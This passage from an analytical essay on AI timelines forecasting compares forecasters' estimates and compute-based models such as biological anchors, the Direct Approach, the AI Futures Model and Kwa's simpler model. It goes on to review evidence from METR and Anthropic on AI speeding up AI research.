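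Erdil and Cotra also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for unexpected delays. He replied that people should add time for delays when they imagine a project step by step, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of the decades-long improvement in computer chips to allow for bad planning. His reply is fair for the growth of compute, but less convincing for the number of steps still required, because no trend shows where human level lies.

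Kokotajlo then wrote a short story in which AI advances quickly, and asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after each stage.

| Stage of the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
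| Early 2025: plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025: millions use it like a co-worker, and it doubles AI researchers' output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: does nearly all of its company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would have learned about equally much from the same evidence, although the percentages make their reactions look very different. From the beginning to the third quarter of 2025, the events multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. Most of their disagreement came from how far away they judged human-level AI to be before the story began.

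The last stage shows how much can depend on wording. Erdil jumped to 95% because he took that stage to mean that AI could do basically all the work of running an AI laboratory. If AI automated only the research, he said, he might raise his estimate a little or not at all. One of the others asked Erdil whether his forecast would change if, in 2025, an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter within about an hour of play. He said it probably would change substantially, moving closer to Cotra's.

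In comments added in early 2025, Cotra said her timeline had become much shorter, mainly because agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a few hours. Kokotajlo still had a median of 2027. Erdil had moved from 40 years to 30.

### What the results of 2025 and 2026 tested

Erdil also described the future he thought most typical, and several parts of it arrived early. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations in five to ten years, AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five, and individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year in ten. Within three years, OpenAI's models were solving open research problems in mathematics, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion, so at least one of them was well past $30 billion. The largest known training run was still about 5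 × 10²⁶ operations. AI had achieved more with a given amount of compute than he expected, but his main claim, that even 10³⁰ operations would not produce AI able to replace people at most tasks, remains untested.

Patel's sceptic made a worse forecast. He estimated that AI would need 10³⁵ operations before it could write a scientific paper, based on the compute at which a model's paper-length text would be indistinguishable from a person's. This assumes AI has to imitate people almost perfectly before it can do their work, but models that reason and check their own attempts turned out not to need such close imitation. The new mathematics also refutes the stronger claim that language models can only repeat what they have read.

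The narrower claim about learning on the job has held up much better. METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index both test self-contained work, so a model could score highly on either without learning anything from one month to the next. Longer notes and better memory tools might make up for that lack of learning, as Cotra suggested in 2023, but nobody has shown that they can do so for a whole job.

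Raw training compute has become a poor measure of ability. Aschenbrenner projected growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶. Yet ability kept rising, and Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the best score rises every six months by about as much as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's forecast of steady gains has been more accurate than his account of where they would come from. Kaplan's examples of models with equal loss and unequal ability also suggest that training compute is a poor measure of ability.

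These results are evidence against the expectation that progress would stop when training runs stopped growing quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months. Todd warned about drawing conclusions from one such jump, which might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. Even if it did, the jump would show that large increases in compute still improve ability.

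Ord's position is harder to refute because he predicted that progress would slow, not stop. In February 2026, he told Tremlett and Ord's readers to expect perhaps a little slowing that year and an appreciable amount from 2027. He thinks extra compute will become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020, unless developers find a new way to use it. He also warned that reinforcement learning makes models look better on benchmarks than they are at other work. The steady rise of the index through 2026 is therefore consistent with his view, and progress in 2027 and 2028 will test it.

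The two-step view from 2023 can also be tested soon. Since GPT-4, the training compute of most Claude models has grown by at most 0.7 orders of magnitude. If methods improved sixfold a year, they added another 2.9, for a total of 3.6 of the four orders that Barnett's reader thought necessary. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would reach four orders by about the middle of 2027. If methods improved only threefold a year, the total so far is 2.5 orders, and it would reach four in the middle of 2028. If each step takes three orders of effective compute, as Barnett assumed, the test would come in 2029 or 2030. The five-step view, which puts human-level AI ten orders above GPT-4, couldn't be tested in the same way until 2033 or 2034, or a few years later if growth slows after 2030.

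## How forecasting models turn the inputs into a probability

A forecasting model takes two inputs from the forecaster. The first is a probability distribution over the *compute requirement*, the amount of effective compute that human-level AI needs, since nobody knows this amount. The second is a projection of effective compute from now until the end of 2036. The forecaster's probability of human-level AI by the end of 2036 is the share of the distribution at or below the effective compute projected for that date.

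### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by half an order a year for six as spending levels off. By the end of 2036 it has grown by 4 + 3 = 7 orders. A forecaster thinks human-level AI needs between 2 and 12 orders more effective compute than today's best models, and considers every value in that range equally likely. Growth of 7 orders covers 5 of those 10 orders, so her probability is 50%. A more sceptical colleague thinks it needs between 5 and 20 orders, again with every value equally likely. The same growth covers only 2 of his 15 orders, so his probability is about 13%.

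| Compute requirement, above today's best models | Growth slows after 2030 (7 orders by 2036) | Growth doesn't slow (10 orders by 2036) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 2 to 12 orders | 50% | 80% |
| Evenly spread from 5 to 20 orders | 13% | 33% |

Even if growth doesn't slow, the sceptic's probability is lower than hers is with slower growth. Real models have many uncertain inputs, so a computer draws a random value for each one, works out when effective compute reaches the requirement, and repeats this many times. The probability of human-level AI by 2036 is the fraction of simulations in which effective compute reaches the requirement by then.

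Today's models are not human-level, so the forecaster also has to rule out any requirement that they already meet. If F is the share of her distribution that effective compute has passed at a given date, then

probability = (F by 2036 − F today) ÷ (1 − F today)

If a forecaster's original range ran from 3 orders of magnitude below today's models to 12 above, growth of 7 orders by 2036 would cover 10 of the 15, or 67%. Once she removes the 3 orders that today's models have already passed, the same growth covers 7 of the remaining 12, or 58%.

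Finally, she has to allow for the chance that the whole approach is wrong, perhaps because human-level AI needs something that compute can't supply. Suppose she gives the model a 70% chance of being roughly right, and human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 if the model is wrong. Neither figure comes from data. Her estimate then falls from 50% to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, and the same adjustment lowers the sceptic's from 13% to 12%.

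### Six models with the same design

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach used this design. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added the effect of AI on AI research. The most detailed of the later models is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a much smaller version of it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

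| Model | What sets the compute requirement | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Comparisons with the human brain | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 |
| Direct Approach | Text that readers can't tell from a scientist's | Impact on the same scale, through automated science | 2033 or 2036 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Comparisons with the brain | AI that can do almost everything | 2040 |
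| GATE | Comparisons with the brain | AI that can do almost everything | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's settings | METR's time horizons | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| METR's smaller model | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 |

Four of the six medians fall between 2030 and 2036, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the four forecasts were independent. The Full Takeoff Model inspired many of the AI Futures Project's modelling choices, and Kwa started from the AI Futures Model. The medians are also for different milestones, and automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than doing nearly all intellectual work.

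### Comparisons with the brain

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. She made six estimates from different comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 methods. She then projected the price of computing, the amount developers would spend and the improvement in methods. With her inputs, the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable was 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the model with a forecasting tournament. If the probability rose evenly from 2030 to 2050, it would be about 20% for 2036.

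Cotra expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it has. She assumed that, from 2025, the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years, and better methods would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these raise effective compute by 0.33 to 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. The actual figure is about 1.2 if methods improve threefold a year. Her rates were averages for the rest of the century, so she had reason to set them below those of a boom, but the gap is still large for the years before 2036. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

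Faster growth would bring the forecast forward only if her estimate of the compute required was about right. That estimate is the weakest part of the model, and Hadshar notes that the results are very sensitive to it. Brains and language models learn so differently that the amount of computation in a brain may be a poor guide to the amount a language model needs. The AI Futures Project argues that forecasters no longer need the comparison, because they can extrapolate from what AI systems do.

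### Text that readers can't tell from a scientist's

The Direct Approach bases its estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. It assumes that if nobody can distinguish an AI's work from a competent person's, the AI is competent too. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. The more text the judge needs to be 90% sure, the better the AI. Once the judge needs more than a whole paper, the AI counts as a scientist's equal.

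The scaling law enters through the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove. On text written by a person, each token raises the log-odds in favour of a human author by an average equal to the reducible loss, if the judge weighs the evidence perfectly. A judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of nine to one therefore needs ln 9, or 2.2, divided by the reducible loss. Real judges use evidence less well, so Epoch AI multiplied the result by a slowdown factor:

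tokens needed = slowdown factor × 2.2 ÷ reducible loss

Under the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has a reducible loss of 0.155. A perfect judge would need 14 tokens of output to identify the model, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would need about 700. For the model to go undetected by the slower judge throughout a paper of 10,000 tokens (an illustrative length), its reducible loss would have to fall to 0.011. That would take about 3 × 10³² training operations under the original fit, or about 2 × 10³⁰ under the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

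Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and the modeller chooses the length of text. Epoch AI gave the factor an 80% chance of lying between 6.6 and 433. With the original fit, the formula's compute requirement rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude if the text is ten times as long or if the judge learns ten times as quickly. Convergence Analysis tried several such changes in Epoch AI's interactive version of the model.

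| Change to the model | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| AI must deceive the judge for ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis thought none of the values it tried were wildly implausible. It also ran a separate version of the model, which appears to use different assumptions about the judge. In that version, replacing the original published scaling law with the corrected one moved the median ten years earlier, from 2054 to 2044, and reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations.

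Epoch AI treated its compute requirement as an upper bound, because an AI might transform science without writing exactly as scientists do. This caution was justified, because AI began solving open mathematical problems with far less compute than the formula requires.

The default version also gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, so if nothing else in the model changes, the 50% chance of arrival by 2033 falls to (50 − 10) ÷ 90, or 44%.

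### Extending the time horizon

Davidson's model and GATE keep the brain-based requirement but let AI speed up its own development. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. As AI automates more of them, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. Davidson's original settings gave a median of 2040, but compute and methods improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

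The AI Futures Model also includes automated research, but in December 2025 its requirement came entirely from METR's time horizons. The forecasters guessed how long a task an AI would have to complete, at an 80% success rate, to count as an Automated Coder, and extended the trend to that length. The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses.

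The task length is one of those guesses. Lifland confirmed in a discussion with AI Futures Project readers that his estimate is 125 years. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

An even more important setting is how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. METR reports that this one number can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If the first doubling takes *d* orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later one takes *r* times as much as the last, then *n* doublings take

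d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

A simplified version of the model shows why the date moves so far. It starts from an 80% time horizon of five hours at the end of 2026. From there, reaching 125 working years, or 250,000 hours, takes 15.6 doublings. The first doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 3.6 months if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The dates use the slowing growth path from the earlier example.

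| Each doubling compared with the last | Effective compute needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20% easier | 1.5 orders | Mid-2028 |
| 10% easier | 2.4 orders | Mid-2029 |
| Equally hard | 4.7 orders | Mid-2032 |
| 10% harder | 10.3 orders | Mid-2043 |

The date in the last row is so late partly because more compute is required, and partly because most of the extra compute has to come after growth has slowed.

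Lifland and Kokotajlo expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. Kokotajlo calculated that if doublings stayed equally hard, his date for the Automated Coder would be five years later, in 2034. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. To reach infinity with a finite amount of compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially.

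A toy model discussed with readers of the AI Futures Project makes this more concrete. The quality of a person's work after *t* hours is h₀ + h*t*, and the quality of an AI's work is a₀ + a*t*. The AI starts ahead, because it knows more, but gains less from each extra hour. The person catches up when

t = (a₀ − h₀) ÷ (h − a)

and that is the AI's time horizon. If the AI's gain per hour improves from 50% of the person's to 90%, the horizon becomes five times as long. A much smaller improvement, from 90% to 98%, makes it five times as long again, and at 100% the horizon is infinite.

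A reader with a background in physics objected that extra time brings diminishing returns to both people and machines, so the lines should bend. He also pointed out that a superhuman programmer doesn't need an infinite horizon. If an engineer spends ten years of a career writing software, a ten-year horizon already exceeds what any one person does. Chess programs passed the best players long ago and have kept improving steadily.

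His second point is the stronger one for a forecast. An AI can become good enough to replace programmers without reaching infinity, so the argument about infinity can't show that doublings get easier before the AI is that good. The toy model gives a reason why they might, but not an estimate of how much easier they would get, and the date depends on that.

The forecasters have since accepted much of this criticism of time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They now extrapolate three trends, and prefer the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as productive, the gain is 0.5, which must double a little over four times to reach 9, the gain from a tenfold speed-up. This speed-up is closer to the milestone than task length is, but good measurements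 of it are scarce. By November 2026, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group thought AI that can replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The forecasters had already argued publicly about the shape of this curve. Their earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The two main forecasters each gave a probability of about 40% to a curve in which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

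titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, showed that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date whatever the starting point, because

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

This sum includes neither the starting time horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Another critic set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the full simulation still gave a median of 2035. The forecasters also gave the 10% no margin of error, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

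titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain at 3% to 30%. In another test, two different curves fitted METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one of them had reached infinity and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. After they fixed all the mistakes that titotal and another critic had pointed out, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They also argued that people have to make decisions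 that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition combined with a model works better than intuition alone.

Both sides have a point. A 30% chance was still high enough to take seriously. But fixing the bugs doesn't answer the objection about the curve, because the data fits several curves that lead to very different dates. A reader who wasn't already inclined to think that doublings get easier would learn little from a model that assumes they do.

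The model that replaced it in December 2025 shows how much a forecast depends on how the model is built. With median settings, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old one put it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five added years to AI providing a smaller speed-up to research before that milestone. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, the need for compute to run experiments added another, and new estimates of other settings added the last. The group says these modelling changes affected its views more than the new evidence did.

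Lifland adjusts his model's results to reach his own forecast. He moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data, and moved the date by which it is 90% likely to have arrived from 2062 to 2085. If the later half of each distribution follows a log-normal curve, these changes lower the probability that it arrives by the end of 2036 from about 70% to 62%. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range on both sides.

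### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to support such a sensitive model. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and his has eight. It leaves out time horizons and tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*. Two equations describe how that share grows:

growth in S per year = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

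*S* is the efficiency of AI methods, *C* is compute and *L* is the number of human researchers. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI can do half of all tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each of the rest. The second equation converts effective compute into automation, and *v* sets how fast automation rises as effective compute grows.

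The second equation implies a compute requirement, although METR doesn't present it as one. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks is 0.6, and at 99% automation it is 99. To reach 99%, the ratio has to rise 165-fold, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of 165^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

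| 1/v | Effective compute needed | Time at the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 orders | 3 years |
| 2.85 (the midpoint) | 6.3 orders | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | 9.3 orders | 8.4 years |

He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and methods improve fivefold a year, which multiply to a starting pace of 13-fold a year. In the full model, faster research makes the dates earlier and slower growth in compute makes them later. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and then its growth slows gradually, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

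The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa chose several assumptions that delay this date, such as that AI never automates all of the research and that its time horizon doesn't accelerate by itself. He found that the date moved beyond 2036 only if both automation was slow and new improvements became much harder to find. He therefore expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or governments or companies deliberately slow it.

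That exception covers most of what sceptics believe. Every simulation uses the same two equations, so none allows for AI getting stuck at, say, 80% of research tasks because the rest require something that more effective compute doesn't provide. A forecaster has to add this possibility herself, as she would with a larger model. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes its settings as educated guesses. He also doubts that he could test it against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

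His version is easier to dispute, though. Someone who disagrees with the result can look at 1/v and question whether a 17-fold increase in effective compute is enough to raise AI's share of research tasks from 50% to 73%, as the midpoint implies.

### A forecast from the record of failure

Davidson also tried to estimate the probability using almost no knowledge of how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains his approach, which treats each year since 1956, when the field began at a conference at Dartmouth College, as a failed attempt to build AGI. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed.

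If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after *n* years of failure it is 1 ÷ (N + n). The probability of success within the next *m* years is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

The probability depends almost entirely on N. The oldest rule for such problems, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, sets N at 2. That rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson looked instead at how long it had taken to develop other ambitious technologies and to settle famous mathematical conjectures.

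An N of 300 reproduces his central estimate, from 2021, of a 4% chance by the end of 2036. Five more years have passed without AI that meets the usual definitions, so the same N now gives a chance of 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to the end of 2036. Laplace's N of 2 gives 12% for the same period.

Davidson also counted attempts in two other ways. If each 1% increase in the total research done so far is an attempt, the probability by 2036 rises to 8%. If each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run is an attempt, it rises to 15%, because fivefold growth in a single year counts as 162 attempts. He gave the three counting methods equal weight, made some smaller adjustments, and arrived at 8%.

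This method ignores nearly everything forecasters have learned from watching AI improve. It would give the same answer even if today's best model could barely write a sentence, so it makes a poor forecast by itself. It is more useful as a fallback for when the compute-based approach is wrong. The forecaster in the worked example assumed 10% in that case, and using Davidson's 8% instead would have lowered her final answer by less than one percentage point.

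### When forecasters overrule a model

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Some of their forecasts were of quantities that the Direct Approach uses as inputs, so Hadshar put those forecasts into the model and compared the result with what the participants had predicted about AI itself.

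| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in methods, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run (2023 or 2024) | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34%–91% | 6%–11% | 6%–20% |
| The model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| The model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
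| The group's own probability by 2070 | Not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' cut the odds of transformative AI by 2070 by a factor of about three. The superforecasters' judgement then cut the odds by a further factor of almost 30. For the experts, the inputs made less than a twofold difference and judgement made an almost tenfold one.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The tournament counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, and AI might write excellent scientific papers without causing that. But the same superforecasters gave a 13% probability to AGI by 2070, which doesn't require such growth, and that is still only about a quarter of the model's 53%.

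Most of the rest must come from distrust of the model. The tournament had no question on how much compute transformative AI would need, so Hadshar had to keep Epoch AI's estimate, which the forecasters might well have rejected. A superforecaster who thought the model had a 7% chance of being right, and ruled out transformative AI by 2070 if it was wrong, would have arrived at a probability of about 3.75%. Hadshar found a similar result with Cotra's model, which gave about 35% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs.

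The superforecasters' direct answers are not very reliable either. They gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. These can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% and 10%.

The superforecasters' inputs have also proved much too low. If the largest training run cost $35 million in 2024 and the cost then grew by 11% a year, the top of their range, it would reach about $530 million in 2050. At the price used earlier for Anthropic's models, xAI's Grok 4 cost about twice that in 2025. This mistake weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' judgement of AI over a calculation. They may still have been right to distrust the model, because spending could grow faster than they expected without producing transformative AI.

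When Lifland allowed for error in his own model, his odds of an Automated Coder by 2036 fell by a factor of only about 1.4. He had built the model and chosen its settings to match his beliefs, so he had less reason to overrule it than the tournament's forecasters had to overrule Epoch AI's model.

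## How AI that speeds up AI research changes the estimate

Most of the newer forecasting models account for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. An AI that does research finds better training methods, those methods make the next AI more capable, and the next AI does more research. This *research feedback* could continue even if a company stopped buying chips, because better methods let the same chips train a better model and run more copies of it. A forecaster who expects strong feedback may therefore predict human-level AI within a few years, even if spending on compute levels off.

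Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI software research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Factory capacity wouldn't limit their work the way it limits the supply of chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for this growing difficulty.

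### The condition for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compares the two effects using a formula from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It increases over time if λ is larger than β, meaning that the *returns to research*, r = λ ÷ β, are above 1.

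When λ is 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by about 2^r, where r is the returns to research. Progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles each time. Efficiency rises only 1.6-fold when r is 0.7, and 2.5-fold when r is 1.3.

The next table shows what happens after AI takes over all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. The first doubling of efficiency takes three months, a figure invented for illustration, and each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

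| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 11 months | 16 months |

At returns of 1.3, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 20 months. No real software could do that, so the returns must fall at some point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one way this could happen, in which AI improves only some of the methods that training depends on. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 55% as much compute, a 1.8-fold gain. However efficient that process becomes, the total gain can't exceed twofold, so progress would speed up and then slow again.

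Even with returns below 1, automating AI research can speed up progress a great deal if the supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose the compute available for research grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and the returns are 0.7. If the number of human researchers grew at the same rate, methods would improve by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. If AI did all the research, each improvement would add to the research effort, and the pace would settle at 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.7) × 0.5, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is more than three times as fast, but it would last only while the supply of chips kept growing.

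### Estimates of the returns

The best data comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated the returns to research effort at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1.

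Epoch AI's median estimates of the returns to research effort were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. But for each it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing research, and none of the results was clearly different from 1. Estimates for the whole American economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32. Returns in software seem unusually high, though perhaps not high enough for feedback to sustain itself.

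*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates the returns to AI research by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency by the logarithm of yearly growth in research effort. It assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that staff and compute for experiments also triple, so the returns are 1. They would be 2.1 with the tenfold yearly improvement that Ho guesses for all stages of training, and 0.7 with the 2.1-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Past progress in methods is therefore too uncertain to show whether the feedback explodes or fades.

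The same paper also examines whether today's partial automation is already enough for the feedback to sustain itself. It estimates that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With returns of 1, the feedback would sustain itself only if those points made research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that period Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That is only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average over those 16 points may be lower than the gain from the latest point.

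### How much AI already speeds up research

METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

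METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

The measured acceleration depends on which models METR counts. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Leaving out unreleased models can also change the picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could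 see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

Outsiders can't check much of the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to trust its judgement. That judgement is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic and its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

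Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research its models do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing such figures so that people outside the company could follow the pace of automation. Anthropic staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each was on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

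In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of the researchers' time, and supervising it now took none, the researchers could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. That is consistent with the size of METR's estimate. However, these percentages rely on Claude to grade its own company's use of Claude, and the tasks it leads may be disproportionately easy.

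*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports mixed results from benchmarks of AI research. Models generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. The paper also cites Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research judgement and in how it carried out the work. Benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real model, so METR's view of the work at Anthropic is more informative. METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

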